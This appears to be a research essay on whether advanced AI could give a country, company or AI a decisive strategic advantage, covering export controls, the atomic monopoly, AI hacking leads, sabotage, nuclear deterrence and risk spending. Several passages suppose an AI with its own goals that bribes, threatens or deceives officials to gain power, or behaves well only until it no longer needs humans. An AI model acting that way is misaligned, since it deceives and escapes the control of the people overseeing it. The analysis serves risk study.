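Members of a bloc that outgrew the rest might also fear that a smaller group within it would then outgrow the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and a single country's government could forbid it.

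He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that got far ahead could make its lead permanent by claiming the rest of the solar system first.

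### Whether a small country or a company could do it

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson had overestimated how much copying would help rivals. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart and understand one of its products, which would be obsolete by then. Leaks would stop too, because AI systems would do the research and no employee would know the secrets. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary military progress. Kokotajlo thought a company, or even a country as small as Israel, might outgrow the rest of the world if it started months or years ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

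Davidson answered that other countries would have AI of their own, perhaps six months behind, and could use it to copy the leader. He also argued that established companies would have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the leader's rival. Kokotajlo expected the leader to get around ASML by buying it, hiring away its staff or going to its suppliers. But he conceded that if Israel were in the lead with 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would catch up fairly quickly.

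Much of this disagreement is about how fast physical capital can grow. In an appendix to the Forethought post, Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, and nine months before a rival catches up. To match the rest of the world's capital of about $400 trillion in that time, the company would have to double its own every month. Davidson expected a doubling to take about a year at first, though he later decided that a burst of AI progress beforehand would make much faster growth more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need more than eight years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow.

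### What a Baumol cap would block

A lasting Baumol cap would block the economic route to a decisive strategic advantage if GDP is the measure. A country with a quarter of world output would take more than 110 years to reach half if its GDP grew 3% a year and everyone else's grew 2%.

The cap wouldn't necessarily stop a country from gaining a decisive physical advantage, since it could come to own most of the world's robots, chips and missiles even if its share of world GDP hardly changed.

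However, a closed production loop doesn't give its owner a growing advantage unless the loop speeds up. Suppose two countries build loops that both grow at Binder's rate of about 0.6 a year, and one starts a year before the other. The early starter will have 1.8 times as many machines as its rival, and the ratio will be the same ten years later. That lead is useful but far from domination. The ratio grows only if the leader's technology keeps improving faster than its rival's, so the physical version of Davidson's argument depends heavily on a lead in research.

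The starting positions also change when measured by the share of world industry that a loop could use, which is what matters for physical growth. By that measure, the United States and its allies look weaker than their GDP suggests. China, for example, makes more than half of the world's steel.

### The atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb is the best historical test of a narrow lead in one overwhelming weapon. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion from 1942 to 1945, which was roughly 0.25% of American GDP over those years and about 0.4% at its peak. The program to build the B-29 bombers that carried the bombs cost more. In 1946, the first full year in which only the United States had atomic weapons, its real GDP fell by more than a tenth because the government bought fewer conventional weapons.

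The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. It didn't give the United States anything like world domination. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. At the start of 1948 it had about 30 aircraft that could drop them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. They didn't expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

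By the time the American stockpile was large, the Soviet Union had its own bomb. For their first test, Soviet scientists closely copied the American plutonium bomb, using a detailed description from spies. American leaders also had little wish to use the monopoly for conquest. They cut their armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years, because soldiers and their families wanted the war to be over.

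A more ruthless government might have gained more from the same four years, and an AI with goals of its own wouldn't have to answer to voters. AI can also spread through a country's armed forces much faster than bombs could, since copying software takes minutes and making plutonium took years. But the Harmon committee's main finding would still apply to many AI weapons, because the ability to do terrible damage to a country is different from the ability to control it.

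### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had a lead in hacking. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations and more than 40 others to fix their software. It also called for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", a policy that would benefit the company.

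Outside reviewers found a real but modest lead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Quinn reported on the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

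Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The participating companies had up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more partly because they searched more. The model found one minor flaw in curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked.

A lead of seven months can still matter for national security. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a risk requiring urgent action. But seven months is a short time to turn hacking into control of a rival. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had a model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, and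 that it initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

Chinese developers were further behind. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability in July, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. These scores don't show how long the gap would take to close. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured the gap in time. The best model that anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

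Defenders can use the same abilities. By June, the organisations with access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and fixing them. This weak link hurts defenders more than attackers, who need only a few unfixed flaws.

A company also keeps its lead only as long as its government allows it. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was again offering models of the same kind to approved security professionals, but the episode is a problem for any scenario in which a company dominates the world without its government's help.

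### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had told the US government first and would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described earlier findings that affected no system in use.

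On December 2, the NSA, America's codebreaking and communications security agency, and two other US agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The following day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement, published later, doesn't claim that they can read protected messages either.

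A state that made such a discovery might have kept it secret. American and British authorities want organisations to finish switching to the new standards by the start of 2031. If a state had found a usable weakness in late 2026 and told nobody, it might have been able to read other countries' messages for about four years, which is how long the atomic monopoly lasted. It might also have been able to read old messages. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, America's adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later.

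Disclosure shortens that period. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. The NSA has urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third may well do so too, whether or not it discloses them.

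Even secret codebreaking has limits. Britain and the United States read much of Germany's most secret radio traffic during the Second World War, but they still needed millions of soldiers to defeat Germany.

### Whether a research lead would widen

Rivals have so far stayed within months of the leading AI companies, but people have done much of the research. If AI takes over that work, the gap in capability will depend on whether copying speeds up as much as discovery. Suppose discovery becomes ten times as fast. If followers still need six months to copy each advance, they will be behind by five years of progress at today's pace. If their own AI lets them copy ten times as fast, the delay will shrink to less than three weeks, and the gap in capability will be about the same as it is now.

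Followers would probably end up between these cases, because they would be using worse AI than the leader. A published method or a stolen model can close a software gap overnight, but only for a country with enough chips to run it on a large scale. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, which should slow theft.

A lead can widen in this way without any GDP growth beyond what is needed to pay for the chips. A Baumol cap therefore obstructs this route least, unless research has tight bottlenecks of its own. This route also gives the leader the strongest reason to hide its progress.

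### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals might sabotage the leader before they know how large its lead will become. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state would try to sabotage any rival that seemed close to building AI far beyond human ability. The state would be in danger whether the rival controlled that AI or lost control of it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on model training and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

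Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, and they want to make it more stable. Among other things, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses.

Three analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, rejected the nuclear analogy. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would attack first, over a danger that may be years away. Attacking another nuclear power's data centres could also start a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the proposed trigger for sabotage is too vague and comes too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors put the danger at the point where AI begins to improve itself rapidly, but outsiders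 may not be able to tell when a laboratory has reached it.

The objections seem strong against MAIM as a reliable system of deterrence, but they are weaker against the simpler claim that a leader has to worry about sabotage. Covert attacks may achieve little, though. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A company can restart training a model from a saved copy even sooner. Bombing a large data centre would cause a longer delay, but the leader may have dozens of them.

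Rivals could not tell from GDP when to act. They would have to watch chip purchases, power lines and construction sites, and this would help them much more against an industrial build-up than against better software. A country that tried to outgrow the rest of the world by building up its industry would be visible and vulnerable to its rivals for years.

### Nuclear deterrence

Russia has roughly 1,700 strategic nuclear warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases. An attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave 17, enough to kill millions of people. A state that wanted complete domination would therefore need near-perfect success against hidden submarines, mobile launchers and the officers who control them, and it couldn't rehearse the attack on the real targets.

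Deterrence also works against a much richer opponent. North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of America's, yet its few dozen warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous. If one country produced 99% of world output, as in the later stages of Davidson's model, other nuclear powers could still refuse to obey it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility that a state with far better AI could overcome these forces, for example by finding submarines or intercepting missiles. Most such methods would require building many sensors and interceptors. Hacking into command systems would require much less equipment, but the attacker could hardly be sure that it had disabled all of them. Deterrence is weakest against an AI that gains power by deceiving or persuading officials, because the attack might go unnoticed.

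### The need for physical forces

Lasting control usually requires people or machines on the ground. American forces defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, then spent years failing to control either country. A common military rule of thumb is that holding a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, holding the population outside the United States would take more than 150 million soldiers or police.

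Robots might do the work instead, but building that many would take more than 50 years at 3 million humanoids a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière think is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. If output started at that level and doubled every year, it would take less than six years. This kind of domination therefore depends heavily on the growth of automated industry and very little on growth in services such as haircuts and hospital care.

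Rulers need far fewer troops if local people cooperate, as the Spanish found in Mexico. Around 1900, Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India with about 70,000 British soldiers, a larger number of Indian soldiers and roughly 1,000 senior civil servants. An AI that could bribe, threaten or persuade enough local officials might rule the same way with little new industry. If people resisted, it would have to spend years building robots or recruiting soldiers, during which its rivals could copy its technology or attack its factories.

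## Whether slow consumer sectors make AI less dangerous

Damaging a country takes much less than controlling it, which requires soldiers, robots or cooperative officials. Slow sectors might seem to offer some protection against damage too. *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a February webinar, suggests that a 75-year delay in explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks.

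Jones used to take comfort from the same delay. In a June podcast published by McDowell (2026), he said he was probably more worried than he had been a year earlier. Weak links delay AI's benefits because production needs every link in the chain to work, but an attacker has to break only one. Jones argues in a 2026 essay that weak links may speed up the risks, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

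### One broken link

Suppose a bank takes ten steps to process a payment, and each step can handle 1,000 payments an hour. If AI makes nine of the steps a hundred times faster, the bank can still process only 1,000 payments an hour. An attacker who stops any one of the steps stops all payments.

Few real systems are that rigid. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, with an elasticity of 0.3 and ten tasks that start with equal cost shares.

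| Change | Output (start = 100) |
|---|---|
| Nine tasks become unlimited | 268 |
| One task becomes unlimited | 105 |
| One task falls by half | 86 |
| One task falls by 90% | 26 |
| One task stops | 0 |

Losing half of one task reduces output by about three times as much as an unlimited amount of that task would add. Jones is right about this asymmetry. Weak links make a given attack more harmful and delay AI's benefits, so fewer of those benefits arrive before the harm, but they don't make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

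The loss also depends on how long the link stays broken. If an attack stopped all production in a country for a week, the country would lose about 2% of a year's output, less than the United States lost in the Covid-19 pandemic. Banks have backup systems, and engineers can route electricity around a damaged line. A lasting catastrophe requires harm that people can't repair, such as a very large number of deaths.

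### What attackers and defenders need

An attack also requires a series of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, as sequences from the first hazard to the final harm. The mapping is meant to help find places to interrupt these sequences, since defenders may need to block only one step.

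Suppose an attack has six steps and a group has a 50% chance of completing each one, so it succeeds 1.6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 90%, the group succeeds 53% of the time. But if AI makes five steps certain and the group still has only a 5% chance of completing the sixth, some difficult laboratory work, it succeeds 5% of the time.

A 5% chance is not very reassuring if many people try, because at least one of 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Jones makes a similar point about a terrorist who asks AI to design a hundred viruses instead of one, though he acknowledges that this might require a laboratory. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, since most groups would fail at the same laboratory work, and some would attract the police.

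Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all AI company leaders, when asked about their biggest fear, name a pathogen that spreads too quickly and silently to stop. Axios calls this plausible rather than likely. It also cites a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities will lead to a catastrophe by 2030.

In computer security, much of the danger from AI depends on whether defenders speed up as much as attackers. Suppose people find five flaws a week in a company's software, and its engineers can fix six. With random arrivals and repair times, the standard formula for a queue gives an average backlog of five flaws, which stay open for an average of a week. If AI makes both discovery and repair four times as fast, the average backlog is still five, but flaws stay open for less than two days on average. If only discovery speeds up, the backlog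 grows by about 14 flaws a week.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the number of exposed weaknesses rises sharply when AI speeds up attackers fourfold and defenders don't use it.

Attackers don't always have the advantage. In contests where AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between success at breaking in and success at defending while keeping services running. The contests left out old software that operators are afraid to update, which is common in hospitals and power companies.

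Jones's argument is strongest for attacks on essential services that run on old software and have few backups. AI can do much of the attacker's work on a computer, while the victims need people to repair the damage. For biological weapons, the argument depends on how much AI helps with laboratory work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. That seems right for banks and power grids. Resilience is harder to rely on in a pandemic, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk.

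### More time to respond

Slow sectors could still make AI less dangerous if they gave governments more time. If a power company takes ten years to let AI control its equipment, no AI can misuse that control during those years. Meanwhile, legislators can watch what happens to the first companies that adopt AI.

A power company's slow adoption of AI doesn't delay attacks from outside. Jones expects AI to match the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer within five years, if it doesn't already, and that would be enough for hacking. Slow adoption may even leave the company without AI to defend itself.

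*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human institutions may not speed up along with AI progress. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow nearly 50-fold while a regulator spent two years writing a rule.

People may also waste the time because little seems to be happening. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the other work they do, which AI hasn't taken over. A voter who judged AI by radiologists' jobs, or by GDP, would conclude that little had changed, even if AI had become very good at reading scans or breaking into computers.

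*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. A government may therefore wrongly take an economist's correct forecast of slow growth to mean that AI will remain weak.

Slow growth could even prolong the danger. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a possible "time of perils", in which people have dangerous technology but aren't rich enough to spend adequately on protection. In their analysis, growing faster may be best because it ends this period sooner. If a Baumol cap slowed income growth while AI became more dangerous, people would have little more money to spend on protection from the new dangers.

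### People who remain necessary

Workers who do the slow tasks could become more valuable. In Jones's account, scarce work earns a high share of income, so people could be well paid even if they did only a few of the economy's tasks. They could also strike, and a government that relied on their taxes would have a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

However, a society can need hairdressers and nurses without its rulers needing them to stay in power. For that, rulers depend more directly on soldiers, intelligence officers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or leak plans. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that governments may use AI in administration, intelligence and decision-making, which would remove some of these human checks. It also proposes that leaders who feel threatened will be more willing to give AI sensitive data and more control.

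These are hypotheses, and the paper acknowledges that AI could instead strengthen institutions by improving records and reducing corruption. But under a Baumol cap, consumer services might employ nearly everyone and hold GDP growth to 2% while a few thousand AI systems replaced the officials whose cooperation a coup would otherwise require. A general strike by those service workers might then harm their neighbours more than the government.

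### Physical work that AI can't do

An AI with its own goals would also need people for as long as robots couldn't maintain power stations and make chips. If it destroyed the economy, its own computers would eventually fail, so it would have a reason to keep people alive and the electricity supply running.

An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs them, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about its goals. It could also pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it. And this kind of dependence doesn't restrain a terrorist who wants the supply chain to break.

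Slow physical work also makes recovery harder. Doctors and nurses have to treat the sick in a pandemic, and electricians have to replace damaged equipment after an attack on the grid. Even with unlimited software, a country might wait months for vaccines or transformers. The Baumol effect also makes it more expensive for hospitals to keep spare beds and staff.

### How developers assess the risk

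AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds by what models can do, rather than by their effect on GDP. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model whose abilities were well below certain "Capability Thresholds", or one that had passed a threshold if the company had put stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's "critical" rating for hacking ability and Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" are also based on what models can do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

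Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The current version, in force since July, includes regular risk reports and rules for outside reviews. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report covers three threats: models acting against their makers' intentions in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Automated research is the closest to an economic measure, but a laboratory could automate its research long before this affected GDP.

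*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic had raised its rating to low by the August 2026 report.

METR reviewed that rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report, had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

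If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, that reassurance will weaken as models improve, and a Baumol cap wouldn't restore it. METR's judgement would be the same whether GDP was growing 2% or 10% a year, unless reviewers could infer something from the difference about what the models could do.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applied the methods American agencies use for road safety and pollution. These agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

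How much to spend also depends on whether the money would reduce the risk. At the best level of spending in Jones's model,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here, s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, the right side is 1.8%.

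Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
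| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |

In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). In his 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones guessed that the world spent about $1 billion a year on AI safety, and said $100 billion would be easy to justify.

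The estimate doesn't depend on fast growth. Jones uses today's value of life, leaves out any benefits from AI and gives no weight to future generations. Faster growth would only raise the figure, because people would be richer and their lives valued more highly. Shulman and Thornley also find in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

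By the table's rough estimates, if slow sectors delayed the danger from 10 years to 20, the best share of GDP to spend each year would fall, but total spending would rise from about 1.6 years of GDP to 2. The remaining risk would fall only from 0.67% to 0.62%. Extra time helps little in this model because half the risk is assumed to be impossible to remove with any amount of spending. A breakthrough in safety research could overturn that assumption.

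Growth does matter to how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits, a separate question that Jones has studied. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. With a common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or even 0.5%. It rises again to about 25% if AI also halves death rates. A lasting Baumol cap would remove the benefit of faster growth, leaving medical progress as the main reason in this model to accept any risk.

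Governments may not spend as much as such calculations justify. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares Jones's figures with American spending on deflecting asteroids. It roughly estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of a deadly impact enough to save an expected 4,000 American lives, at a cost of $750,000 per life. The United States has therefore acted as if a life were worth a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones used, although only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey said NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

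Chevalier suggests that people may misjudge unlikely dangers, and that each country may hope others will pay to prevent them. Both problems could be worse for AI, because nobody can calculate its risk the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and a country that slows its own AI development gives up income. When she wrote in September 2025, the American government had maintained funding for asteroid defence in its 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.
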